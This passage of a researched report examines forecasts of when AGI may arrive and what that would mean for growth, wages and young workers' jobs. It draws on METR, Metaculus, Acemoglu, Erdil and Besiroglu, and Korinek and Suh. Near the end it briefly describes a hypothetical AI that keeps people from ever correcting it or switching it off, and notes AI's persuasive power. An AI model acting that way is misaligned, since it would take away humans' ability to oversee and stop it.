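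The forecasters then adjusted the model's results by hand to reflect their doubts. Brendan Halstead's version of the model gave a 70 per cent chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90 per cent by January 2035, and he lowered these to 60 and 80 per cent. Eli Lifland moved his dates later to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. Kokotajlo and Lifland disagreed much more about what happens if the trend does not continue than about the trend itself. In August their median dates were only about two years apart (November 2027 for Kokotajlo and January 2030 for Lifland), but their 90 per cent dates were about 40 years apart (April 2030 and October 2070).

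### The forecast after METR's November report

The project's medians had already shifted to earlier dates before August. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. A larger change came in November, after METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of help from AI.

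Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. A reader who took the midpoint of that range, 50 per cent, and put the chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent arrival before 2028 at 30 per cent would have an unconditional forecast of 35 per cent.

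Lifland and his co-authors use a form of Bayes's rule in one of their methods. They ran many simulated futures and kept those that matched the acceleration METR had estimated, which gave a median of February 2027 for the arrival of the superhuman researcher. But this method can only reweight futures already in the model, and even the most aggressive version of the model had given less than a 4 per cent chance to so much acceleration by November. An outcome that unlikely is also evidence against the model, and Lifland and his co-authors have not yet settled what was wrong with it.

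Their simpler extrapolations point to dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the methods draw on data from Anthropic. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company, which then redacted the most important evidence from their report as commercially sensitive. Cotra, who now works at METR, said that some of the evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". She also called for much more concrete evidence, and of better quality.

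Data from other companies suggest slower progress. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites figures on internal AI use at OpenAI and Google. From June to October 2026, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's chart would imply. METR's tasks have clear tests of success, unlike most real work, so both sets of figures can be accurate. The disagreement is about which kind of task holds back AI research. thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent but, barring a slowdown, would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

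### Metaculus

Metaculus is a website that combines predictions from anyone who wants to make them. About 1,900 people have forecast when developers will announce the first general AI system, and in late October 2026 their median was November 2030. The median has not moved steadily in one direction. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) showed an earlier one in February 2025, and the page of a related question by Anthony (2020) showed a much later one that October.

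| Date of forecast | 25% chance by | 50% chance by | 75% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | October 2026 | April 2030 | April 2038 |
| October 2025 | October 2028 | June 2033 | June 2045 |
| October 2026 | March 2028 | November 2030 | October 2036 |

Sarma and colleagues consider it meaningful that forecasts made by different methods have moved towards earlier dates. Metaculus's median forecast has also moved earlier over several years, but in 2025 it moved later by three years over eight months, then most of the way back over the next twelve months.

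The question has fixed criteria. One, listed in Manifold's prediction-market copy of the question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, is that a single system must reliably pass a two-hour conversation test, using text, images and sound, in which judges try to expose it as a machine. Sarma and colleagues note that some of the site's AGI questions also include robotics tests. By contrast, the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* predicts only "AGI 2027", and Lee objects that nobody can score this prediction a year later because it doesn't define AGI.

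Metaculus does not directly ask whether AGI is feasible, but its community forecast of when AGI will arrive implies an answer. In February 2025 the community gave a 1.7 per cent chance that AGI would arrive after 2199 or never. This is much lower than the 20 per cent chance of no AGI before 2100 given by the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. The two forecasts have different targets. The incentives also differ, because a Metaculus forecaster who predicts "never" cannot be proved right within a lifetime.

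Metaculus gives general AI only a 25 per cent chance of arriving by March 2028, a later forecast than the AI Futures Project's for white-collar work. Part of the gap is unrelated to present methods, because the Metaculus date allows for regulation, war and any pause by the companies, while the AI Futures forecasts exclude deliberate slowdowns. The October figures also predate METR's report.

Neither date shows how much the forecasters trust present methods. The Metaculus dates imply roughly a 70 per cent chance of general AI by 2035. Under the hypothetical probabilities used earlier, a forecaster would reach that figure by giving present methods about an 83 per cent chance of working. But a forecaster who gave them only a 50 per cent chance could also reach it, by putting the probability of AGI by 2035 at 90 per cent if they work and 50 per cent if they don't.

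## What feasibility does to forecasts of economic growth

Besides AGI's arrival date, economic growth depends on what share of all work machines take over, how quickly they do so, and how much the work left to people limits total output. Doubts about feasibility mainly affect forecasts of the share and the speed. Published estimates range from less than a tenth of a percentage point of extra growth a year to total growth of more than 30 per cent a year, mostly because of different assumptions about these three factors.

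### Acemoglu's calculation

The best-known low estimate comes from *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2024), in which the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu estimated how much AI would raise total factor productivity (TFP) over ten years. TFP is output per unit of combined labour and capital, so it rises when an economy produces more from the same workers and equipment.

He used a version of Hulten's theorem. If a technology makes some tasks cheaper, TFP rises by roughly those tasks' share of the economy multiplied by the average saving on them. In the same way, a bakery that spends 5 per cent of its budget on bookkeeping and halves that bill cuts its total costs by 2.5 per cent. Acemoglu's estimate multiplies four numbers:

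- **Tasks exposed to AI, about 20 per cent.** A task counts as exposed if a language model, alone or with extra software, could at least halve the time it takes.
- **Share of those that companies can profitably automate within ten years, 23 per cent.** This comes from a study of computer vision.
- **Saving on labour, about 27 per cent.** This is an average from experiments in which people wrote documents or answered customers with AI's help.
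- **Labour's share of the cost of these tasks, about 53 per cent.**

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.53 ≈ 0.0066

The gain is 0.66 per cent after ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu thought even this might be too high, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn, so he lowered it to about 0.53 per cent.

The 20 per cent is a judgement about feasibility, since it depends on what AI can do. The 23 per cent is about price and accounts for machines that can do a job but cost too much. The 27 per cent reflects both price and a judgement about feasibility. It comes from experiments in which people still did the work and AI only helped them, whereas a machine that did the whole task for a tenth of the wage would save 90 per cent.

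| Assumptions | Exposed | Profitable | Saving on labour | TFP gain after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's | 20% | 23% | 27% | 0.66% |
| AI can help with three times as many tasks | 60% | 23% | 27% | 2.0% |
| AI can help with every task | 100% | 23% | 27% | 3.3% |
| AI does 60% of tasks for a tenth of the wage | 60% | 23% | 90% | 6.6% |
| The same, and most of it is profitable | 60% | 80% | 90% | 23% |

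Someone who came to believe that AI could help with every task, but kept their other assumptions, would raise their forecast of annual growth by only about a third of a percentage point. In the last row, AI adds about two points a year, which would roughly double American growth, but only if machines can cheaply replace people across most of the economy.

Other economists have made similar calculations with different inputs. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) uses Acemoglu's framework but counts a job as exposed if generative AI could automate at least half of its activities. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports the Penn Wharton result as a gain of 1.5 per cent by 2035. It also cites Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who estimated 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points of extra TFP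 growth a year, up to almost twenty times Acemoglu's figure.

None of these estimates assumes AGI. AEI's *A World with Smart AI but Not Human-Level AI* (2025) points out that most of the optimistic forecasts from banks and consultancies don't either. These forecasts treat generative AI like the steam engine or the internet and put growth nearer 3 per cent than 30. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's whole effect on the economy but leaves out the most important ways AI could affect it. The objection matters most for AI that does research, because such AI accounts for much of the growth in models that predict very fast growth.

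### How far the remaining tasks hold back output

Hulten's theorem works well for small savings. If machines take over half the economy, the effect on output depends on how well plentiful inputs can make up for scarce ones, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is 0, production needs inputs in fixed proportions, so a factory with wheels for a thousand cars and engines for ten can build only ten cars. When σ is higher, more of one input can partly make up for a shortage of another.

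Suppose an economy has ten equally important tasks, σ is 0.5, and the only input besides machines is labour. Output is then the harmonic mean of the work done on each task:

Y = 10 / (1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + … + 1/x₁₀)

A hundred workers, ten on each of ten tasks, produce an output of 10. If machines do five of the tasks free and in unlimited amounts, the terms for those five fall to zero, and the hundred workers move to the other five, twenty on each. Output becomes 10 / (5/20) = 40, four times as much. If machines do nine of the tasks, all hundred workers can do the last one, and output becomes 10 / (1/100) = 1,000, a hundred times the original.

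In general, automating a share b of the tasks multiplies output by 1/(1 − b)². Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, derive the formula for any σ below 1, which in this notation is

[1 / (1 − b)]^(1/(1 − σ)).

| Share automated | Output if σ = 0 | Output if σ = 1/3 | Output if σ = 0.5 | Yearly growth if σ = 0.5 and it takes 20 years | The same over 80 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
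| 50% | × 2 | × 2.8 | × 4 | 7% | 1.7% |
| 75% | × 4 | × 8 | × 16 | 15% | 3.5% |
| 90% | × 10 | × 32 | × 100 | 26% | 5.9% |
| 99% | × 100 | × 1,000 | × 10,000 | 58% | 12% |
| 100% | No limit | No limit | No limit | – | – |

Only full automation removes the limit on output, so if Landgrebe and Smith are right that no program can match people in open-ended situations, the limit remains, though it could be high. If LeCun is right that AGI needs a different method, output starts to rise later, but the limit doesn't change.

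If machines are expensive or few in number, the assumption that automated tasks are free no longer holds. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that if AI never adds more than nine times the work people now do on each task, output can rise at most tenfold, even with full automation. In 2023 they estimated that all the world's computing hardware could run at most about 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the 165 million people in the American labour force. That estimate assumes that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is enough to match a brain. If matching a brain takes 10¹⁷, the same hardware could run only a million.

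The value of σ is also uncertain. Erdil and Besiroglu take a range of 0.45 to 0.87 from research on the American economy, but that research measures how easily capital has replaced labour in the past. Nobody has measured how well an abundance of automated legal advice would make up for a shortage of nurses.

The pace of automation can matter as much as its final extent. If σ is 0.5 and machines take over one percentage point of today's tasks each year, output grows by 2 per cent in the first year, 4 per cent in the 51st and 23 per cent in the 91st, and growth passes 30 per cent in the 93rd. If machines instead take over 1 per cent of the *remaining* tasks each year, growth stays at 2 per cent for ever, and after a century people still do 37 per cent of today's tasks. The two paths are nearly identical for the first decade, so no one could tell from early data which path the economy was on.

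### Models of full automation

Once machines can do every task, an economy can get more workers by building more machines. Human populations cannot grow nearly as fast as investment, and many economists think this slower population growth has limited economic growth since the Industrial Revolution.

The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones treat AI as the latest stage in a long history of automation. According to Erdil and Besiroglu's summary, their model can produce steady growth even when automation is nearly complete, because of Baumol effects. When some goods become very cheap, people spend a growing share of their income on things that have not, such as personal care, and overall growth depends increasingly on those. But if AI also automates research, growth can speed up, and under some conditions output approaches infinity in a finite time. No real economy could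 do that, so the result means only that the model predicts acceleration until something outside the model stops it.

Erdil and Besiroglu describe two ways in which full automation could cause growth of 30 per cent a year. One is through ideas. A new building gets crowded as more people use it, but any number of people can use a formula. They write output as

Y = A × K^β,

where K is the stock of machines, including AI workers, A is productivity, and β measures how much extra machines add. Research raises A, but each improvement is harder to find than the last. Doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by a factor of about 2^0.32, or 1.25, on an estimate for the American economy by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. If β is 1, doubling the machines and the research together multiplies output by 2 × 1.25 = 2.5. The larger output pays for still more machines, so growth accelerates.

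Growth accelerates whenever β is above 0.68. β might fall to 0.68 if land or energy were scarce. Doubling the machines would then raise output by only 60 per cent. The gain from research would bring the total increase to just 100 per cent, so growth would no longer speed up.

The other route needs no new ideas at all, only cheap AI workers. Erdil and Besiroglu find that the economy would grow by more than 30 per cent a year if

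c ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000,

where c is the cost of an AI system that does one person's work and s is the share of output that the economy saves and invests. If a brain's work takes 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, c was about $15,000 at 2023 prices, and saving 20 per cent of output would be enough. Rich countries have often saved that much. At 10¹⁶ the cost is $150,000, and the economy would have to save everything it produced. At 10¹⁷ it is $1.5 million, which no saving rate could support.

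Disagreement about neurons therefore leads to disagreement about growth, though perhaps not a lasting one. If performance per dollar keeps rising by 49 per cent a year, the rate Epoch AI measured, computing will become ten times cheaper in about six years and a hundred times cheaper in about twelve. However, the calculation leaves out robot bodies and assumes that a rush to buy chips would not raise their price.

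Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine objections and judge that none is likely to prevent explosive growth by itself. On natural resources, for example, they note that the Earth receives about a thousand times as much solar energy as people use, and that towns and cities cover only about 1.5 per cent of habitable land. Explosive growth would also require factories to expand very quickly. China's economy sustained growth of about 10 per cent a year and briefly reached about 15 per cent, and they think AI could help double that peak rate. They find it more plausible that automation will be slow because some tasks, such as physical ones, need far more compute and data than others.

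Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) joins technical and economic assumptions in one simulation, which works in a loop:

1. Investment in chips and better algorithms raises effective compute.
2. Effective compute determines which tasks AI can do and how many digital workers are available to do them.
3. Digital workers, people and other capital produce output, and part of that output pays for more investment in AI.

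Users choose how much effective compute full automation requires, much like the compute requirements in Cotra's biological anchors. They can also change how well AI labor substitutes for human labor and how quickly companies can build factories. Someone who doubts that present learning methods are sufficient can represent that doubt by raising the compute requirement, but this assumes that more compute can make up for a missing idea.

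*GATE*'s simplifications bias its growth forecasts in both directions. A single planner makes all the investment decisions for the good of consumers and, in the standard version, foresees everything. This probably makes investment faster and better directed than in real markets. The model also ignores shortages of training data and uses a fixed list of tasks, so people never find new kinds of work. But it leaves out all productivity growth that does not come from AI, which makes growth look slower.

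### The debate between Besiroglu and Clancy

Matt Clancy, an economist then at Open Philanthropy, thinks such models cannot support confident forecasts. In June 2023 Clancy and Besiroglu, in *The Great Inflection?*, debated what would happen if AI could do most or all tasks people do. They defined explosive growth as at least ten times the past century's average growth rate for at least ten years. Besiroglu gave it a 65 per cent chance if such AI arrived, and Clancy gave it 10 to 20 per cent.

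Clancy notes that machines replaced dockworkers, assembly-line workers and human calculators, yet American income per person kept growing by about 2 per cent a year. He explains this with a simple version of Aghion, Jones and Jones's model. Suppose that inventing new technology takes many different tasks, all essential, and that each needs 1 per cent more hours every year because discoveries get harder. If machines take over 1 per cent of the tasks each year, the people they replace can move to the remaining tasks and supply just enough extra hours. Growth then stays steady as automation continues, and would speed up only if machines took over tasks much faster or took over all of them.

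Besiroglu agrees that explosive growth probably needs faster or full automation, and he expects both. Earlier machines each did a small part of a job, and companies had to reorganise around them at great expense. An AI that could do everything a person can would take over many tasks at once with less reorganisation. Companies can also buy more compute much faster than they can train engineers. He thinks the world will have enough compute to automate 90 per cent of tasks no more than a few decades after it has enough for the first 20 per cent. In the worked example, reaching 90 per cent in twenty years gives growth of 26 per cent a year.

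Clancy expects "a billion little bottlenecks" to slow growth. Crops take time to grow and diseases take time to progress, however clever the researcher. Many jobs leave no written record for a machine to learn from, so an AI might have to learn them as slowly as a human apprentice does. People like to watch human musicians, and laws require human doctors and lawyers. Some work, such as advertising, mostly cancels out a rival's work. The products of fully automated industries could become so cheap that they hardly count in GDP. Clancy doesn't think any one of these would prevent explosive growth, but he thinks together they probably would.

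Besiroglu replies that a laboratory in a hurry could launch a hundred rocket designs at once instead of one a year, and that simulations could replace some experiments. Clancy fairly calls these answers speculative, but his own forecast depends on obstacles that nobody has measured. At the end of the debate, Besiroglu says that any probability between 25 and 75 per cent strikes a reasonable balance, a range wide enough to show how little can be concluded from the models.

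Part of the disagreement is really about feasibility. An AI that has to learn each job slowly, or has no capable robot body, is not yet the AI that the question assumed. The rest is about economics and institutions, and it makes more difference to the final forecast than doubts about AGI do. Besiroglu put the chance of such AI this century at about 80 per cent, so

P(explosive growth) = 0.80 × 0.65 = 0.52.

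This fits the "about even" odds that Besiroglu and Erdil gave for widespread automation and explosive growth by 2100. Karger and colleagues describe those odds as conditional on the AI existing, which understates the pair's confidence. With the same 80 per cent chance of AGI, Clancy's figures give an 8 to 16 per cent chance of explosive growth. Someone who gave AGI only a 30 per cent chance but agreed with Besiroglu about its effect on growth would put the chance of explosive growth at about 20 per cent, which is higher than Clancy does.

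### What economists forecast if AI advances quickly

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed a larger group of 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in industry or policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Each gave an overall forecast of American economic growth, then separate forecasts for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms people at most cognitive and physical tasks and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do now, so it roughly meets the definition of AGI. The scenarios describe what AI can do, but respondents had to judge how widely companies would use it.

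| Median forecast of yearly GDP growth | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, rapid progress | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Even people who work on AI expect rapid progress to bring growth of about 5 per cent, not 30. The economists were very unsure, though, with a median 80 per cent range of 1 to 7 per cent for 2045–49 under rapid progress.

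The economists gave the slow scenario a 38.6 per cent chance, the moderate one 47.4 and the rapid one 14.0. With their growth forecasts for each scenario, the weighted sum for 2025–29 is

0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3 ≈ 2.5 per cent,

which matches their overall forecast. An economist with these views who became certain of rapid progress would raise the forecast by only 0.8 points. Economists who all assume rapid progress disagree by more than that, since the middle half of their forecasts runs from 2.9 to 4.5 per cent.

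Karger and colleagues broke down the variance of the whole sample of economists' forecasts by source. For growth up to 2030, disagreement about AI's effects at a given level of progress accounted for 16.1 per cent of the variance, and disagreement about how fast AI would progress for only 0.3 per cent. Almost all the rest came from individual economists' own uncertainty. The economist Tom Cunningham had argued the opposite in 2025, that people disagree mainly about AI rather than economics.

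The result probably understates the effect of feasibility. The scenarios stop at 2030, so two economists who both assume slow progress until then may expect very different machines in 2045, and the calculation treats that difference as a disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues also acknowledge that people may have imagined different AI abilities under the same scenario, and that their sample may have missed people who expect the fastest progress. The survey screen prominently displayed past growth rates, which may have kept forecasts close to them.

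The economists' numbers imply very limited automation. If growth rose to 3.5 per cent instead of staying at 2.5, the American economy would be 25 per cent larger in 2050. In the worked example, automating 11 per cent of tasks with free machines would have the same effect. Real machines are not free, so the economists may have assumed that more tasks are automated, with a smaller saving on each. Even so, they seem to expect companies to leave most of the work to people in 2050, even if AI has outperformed people at most tasks since 2030.

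The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* summarises the survey and the economists' reasons for their forecasts. Some said that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity after they became widespread. Others cited shortages of chips and power, an ageing population and trade wars, or doubted that a rich country could sustain double-digit growth, since none ever has. Respondents with the highest growth forecasts often expected AI to make major scientific discoveries, which also drive acceleration in Erdil and Besiroglu's model.

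### Slow adoption

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that growth would be gradual even if AI became extremely capable. They distinguish between advances in AI methods, the products companies build with them, and the slow spread of those products through the economy. Better models may appear every few months, but a hospital still has to test a new product, retrain its staff, decide who is liable for mistakes and satisfy regulators, and better models do little to speed that up. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the large economic effects to take decades.

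Their main precedent is electricity. Factory owners who simply replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The big gains came decades later, after owners redesigned their buildings and production lines around many small motors.

In the worked example, a task that companies refuse to hand over to AI limits output just as much as one that AI cannot do. If AI could do 90 per cent of tasks but companies let it do only half, output would rise fourfold instead of a hundredfold. Spread over forty years, that adds about 3.5 per cent a year, which would be extraordinary by the standards of the past century but far short of explosive growth.

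Besiroglu's answer to Clancy also applies here. Unlike an electric motor, which could not redesign the factory, an AGI could do much of the planning, retraining and paperwork that adoption requires. New companies could also build themselves around AI from the start and take customers from older ones. Erdil and Besiroglu add that the money at stake would make restrictions hard to maintain. Britain once banned skilled workers from emigrating and restricted exports of machinery, but smugglers carried both abroad from the 1780s until the 1840s, when Parliament repealed the bans. Although the bans failed, industrial technology still took decades to spread.

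These replies are most convincing for work that people do on computers. A new accounting firm can open with AI staff within a week, but a new hospital needs a building and a licence. The replies also hold only if AI can run a project without much help, and current systems still need human help on many longer tasks.

Data on use so far fits slow adoption. Karger and colleagues cite an estimate that generative AI assisted 3.35 per cent of American work hours in 2024. If it saved 27 per cent of the time in those hours, as in Acemoglu's calculation, labour productivity would have risen by about 0.9 per cent in total over the years since ChatGPT appeared. A gain of that size is hard to detect when labour productivity already grows by about 2 per cent a year. In March 2026 Karger and colleagues still found it difficult to separate any effect on the whole economy from ordinary fluctuations.

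The median economist expects AI to assist 10 per cent of work hours in 2030, or 24 per cent if progress is rapid. At the same 27 per cent saving, raising that share from 3.35 to 24 per cent would add a little under one point a year to labour productivity growth. The economists' forecast rises by 1.2 points under rapid progress, from 2.0 to 3.2 per cent. They therefore seem to be forecasting the gradual spread of a better assistant, although the rapid-progress scenario describes a machine that could replace the person it assists.

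## What feasibility does to forecasts of work, wages and social harm

Wages can fall even when the economy is growing fast. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) simulate an economy whose output grows by 18 per cent a year once machines can do every task, while wages fall by more than half and stay there. If some tasks always remain for people, wages in the same model can rise for ever. Doubts about AGI can therefore change whether wages are forecast to rise or fall, as well as by how much.

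### Tasks ranked by the computation they need

Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, economists at the University of Virginia, build their model in five steps:

1. All human work consists of very small tasks. Teaching a class, for example, includes recalling a theory, preparing slides and reading students' faces.
2. The model ranks these tasks by how much computation a machine needs to do them. Adding two numbers takes one operation, while walking over rough ground takes a great many, though people find it easy.
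3. At any time, machines can do every task below a certain point in the ranking. That point rises exponentially as computing improves.
4. Below that point, a unit of capital can do the same work as a worker. Above it, only people can do the work.
5. As in the earlier growth examples, tasks are only imperfect substitutes for one another.

Wages then depend on how scarce workers are. Let Φ be the share of tasks that machines can do, K the amount of capital and L the amount of labour. Workers are scarce as long as

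K / L > Φ / (1 − Φ).

If machines can do 90 per cent of tasks, workers stay scarce only when the economy has more than nine units of capital per worker. With less capital than that, some people have to do tasks that machines can also do, and everyone's wage falls to the cost of using a machine for the same work.

Suppose the elasticity of substitution is again 0.5, and L is 1. While workers are scarce, output Y and the wage w are

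Y = 1 / [Φ²/K + (1 − Φ)²] and w = [(1 − Φ) × Y]².

With ten units of capital per worker, these formulas give the following results.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Workers' share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 91% or more | 11 | 1 | 9% |

In Korinek and Suh's model, automation raises wages at first because people can concentrate on the tasks that machines can't do. Once machines can do about 70 per cent of tasks, wages fall because too many people are crowding into too few tasks. Most of the fall comes before machines can do everything. When tasks are harder to substitute for one another, wages keep rising until machines can do about 80 per cent of tasks and then drop by about 85 per cent.

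### The race between automation and investment

The table holds capital fixed, but automation makes machines more profitable, so people build more of them. More machines make workers scarcer again and push wages up. With Korinek and Suh's values, capital can grow in the long run by (0.5 − 0.04 − 0.1) / 2 = 18 per cent a year. The four numbers are, in order, productivity, impatience, the wear on machines, and how strongly households prefer steady consumption.

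If the ranking has no top and machines take over a constant share of the remaining tasks each year, the outcome depends on how that share compares with the 18 per cent.

| Remaining tasks automated each year | Long-run wage growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 5% | 10% |
| 9% | 18% |
| 15% | 6% |
| More than 18% | None, after a collapse |

Faster automation is better for workers up to a rate of 9 per cent, because the economy has unused capital. Above that rate, investment can't keep up. Different starting assumptions would change all these figures, but wages would still rise with the speed of automation up to some rate and fall beyond it.

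In Korinek and Suh's model, if there is a limit to how complex human tasks can be, machines eventually learn to do all of them and wages collapse, however much people save. Korinek and Suh ran four simulations and took their AGI timelines from the range of 5 to 20 years that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, gave in May 2023.

| Scenario | What machines take over | What happens to wages |
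|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, for ever | They rise with output, at about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before machines can do everything |
| Aggressive AGI | Every task within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | A large share quickly, then a long tail slowly | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

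In these simulations, a collapse leaves wages about 64 per cent below their starting level.

### What it would mean for AGI to be impossible

If Landgrebe and Smith are right, machines never automate every task in the ranking, as in the business-as-usual and bout-of-automation scenarios. Doubts about hardware affect how soon machines reach the top. Korinek and Suh, citing Carlsmith, argue that the ranking has a top because the brain's computing power is finite. Raising the estimate of one brain's computing power from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second would put the top a hundred times higher. If the price of computing keeps falling at its recent rate, that would delay the collapse by about twelve years but not prevent it. LeCun's view also implies a delay.

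*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), which restates Korinek and Suh's model, warns that wages may decline if automation is too fast, even if it is never complete. Scarce resources can also lower wages. When Korinek and Suh assume that land and minerals account for a tenth of output, wages in the business-as-usual scenario peak after about ten years, and workers stop being scarce after 25. That result requires the share of tasks left to people to shrink towards zero. If automation stopped permanently at 90 per cent of tasks and resources were not scarce, wages in the model would reach almost ten times their starting level once investment had caught up.

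Workers can also suffer large losses even when the average wage does not fall. If people differ in the hardest task they can do, those whose skills machines have passed earn only what it would cost to use a machine instead, while the shrinking group who can still do harder tasks earns more and more. Most workers could therefore do badly even without AGI.

AGI would not necessarily keep wages low either. People may insist on human judges and priests, and if there were enough such jobs, labour would stay scarce. Machines that do research could also raise the productivity of everything, including human work, so wages would grow again after collapsing.

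### Young workers in 2026

The evidence on jobs so far mostly concerns people at the start of their careers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, use payroll records covering millions of American workers up to June 2026. They find no widespread job loss, but employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with that of their less-exposed peers. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

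*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the economists' own summary, reports that young people's employment had fallen by about 11 per cent since November 2022 in the more exposed occupations and risen by about 10 per cent in the others. The 19 per cent gap comes from dividing 0.89 by 1.10, which gives 0.81, so it doesn't mean that 19 per cent of the jobs disappeared. The gap was 15 per cent in the data to July 2025. It is mainly due to companies hiring fewer young people, and so far it shows up much more in employment than in base pay.

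David Deming, an economist at Harvard, suspects that remote work has reduced junior hiring. He told the American broadcaster OPB, in *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026), that the decline began about six months before ChatGPT came out. OPB also reports a Federal Reserve Bank of New York analysis, which found that companies are less likely to hire recent graduates for jobs that people can do remotely, and that AI did not explain the rise in young workers' unemployment. Beginners may be harder to train over video calls. According to Fortune (2026), economists at Google blamed interest rates instead.

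Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap remains after they control for exposure to remote work and interest rates, and that it kept widening long after interest rates peaked. Their best evidence is that young people's employment fell in occupations where AI mostly does the task itself, but was flat or rising where AI mostly helps a person do it. Remote work doesn't obviously explain that difference. But a language model can do many of the jobs that people can do from home, so the effects of AI and remote work are hard to separate.

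The economists also acknowledge that some of the divergence began before generative AI was in wide use, that the gap shrinks when they account for education, and that it is larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys. They describe their results as patterns, not estimates of AI's effect. SIEPR, an economic research institute at Stanford, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of exposed young workers in the United States and Britain, starting in 2022, a date that could fit either explanation.

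The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* concludes that AI is probably not behind the weak job market. It reports that unemployment has risen over three years among young people both with and without degrees, even though graduates are considerably more likely to work in occupations exposed to AI. This is a fair argument against a large overall effect, but it doesn't rule out the gap that the payroll data show. A graduate who can't get a customer support job and works in a warehouse instead widens the gap without adding to unemployment.

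### Why the data do not yet separate the scenarios

Even if AI caused the entire gap, the gap would be consistent with a future with or without AGI. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, machines can do about 61 per cent of tasks at the start. Four years later they can do about 62 per cent under business as usual and 69 per cent in the baseline AGI scenario. No official statistic measures that share, because the model divides work into much smaller tasks than any list of occupations does. Wages would not distinguish the two scenarios by then either, since they rise at first in both.

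The data cover the first tasks that machines could do, not the last ones, where the scenarios differ most. Employment has weakened for young workers in jobs that rely on textbook knowledge and grown for experienced workers in jobs that rely on knowledge gained through practice. In the model, machines might never be able to do all the tasks that require such practical knowledge, or those tasks might simply be the next ones they learn to do.

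A collapse in wages wouldn't show whether machines will eventually take over everything either, since wages also collapse in the bout of automation scenario, where machines never do. Observers might have to wait until about the ninth year to see whether wages recovered.

The data count against the fastest scenario. If its five years had started with Hinton's estimate in May 2023, wages would have collapsed by around the middle of 2026, and they haven't. But the model leaves out the time companies need to reorganise, so a slightly later start or slower adoption would still fit the data.

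### Harms that do not need AGI

Some harms depend very little on whether machines ever reach artificial general intelligence. A program that finds a flaw in a hospital's software can help criminals shut the hospital down, even if it could never do a nurse's job. The program doesn't have to be reliable either, because an attacker can try a thousand times and needs to succeed only once.

AI can also persuade people without being AGI. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compares AI with 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically had about 10,000 canvassing conversations. The canvassers shifted people's attitudes by 6.9 percentage points, and AI shifted them by 5.9 points more (95 per cent confidence interval 4.3 to 7.5). The canvassers had to work in text, without the voice and face they normally rely on, so they might do better in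 person. But much political argument now happens in text, and a company can run millions of AI conversations at once.

Permanent loss of human control, by contrast, would require nearly the whole range of abilities in the definition of AGI. To keep people from ever correcting it or switching it off, a system would have to out-plan many opponents for years while keeping its own computers and power supply running. Near-total loss of paid work also requires machines that can do almost everything cheaply. In Korinek and Suh's model, everyone still has work after wages collapse, so people would lose their jobs only if wages fell below what they could live on or below the legal minimum.

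A forecast of any of these harms has two parts:

P(harm) = P(AGI) × P(harm if AGI) + P(no AGI) × P(harm if no AGI).

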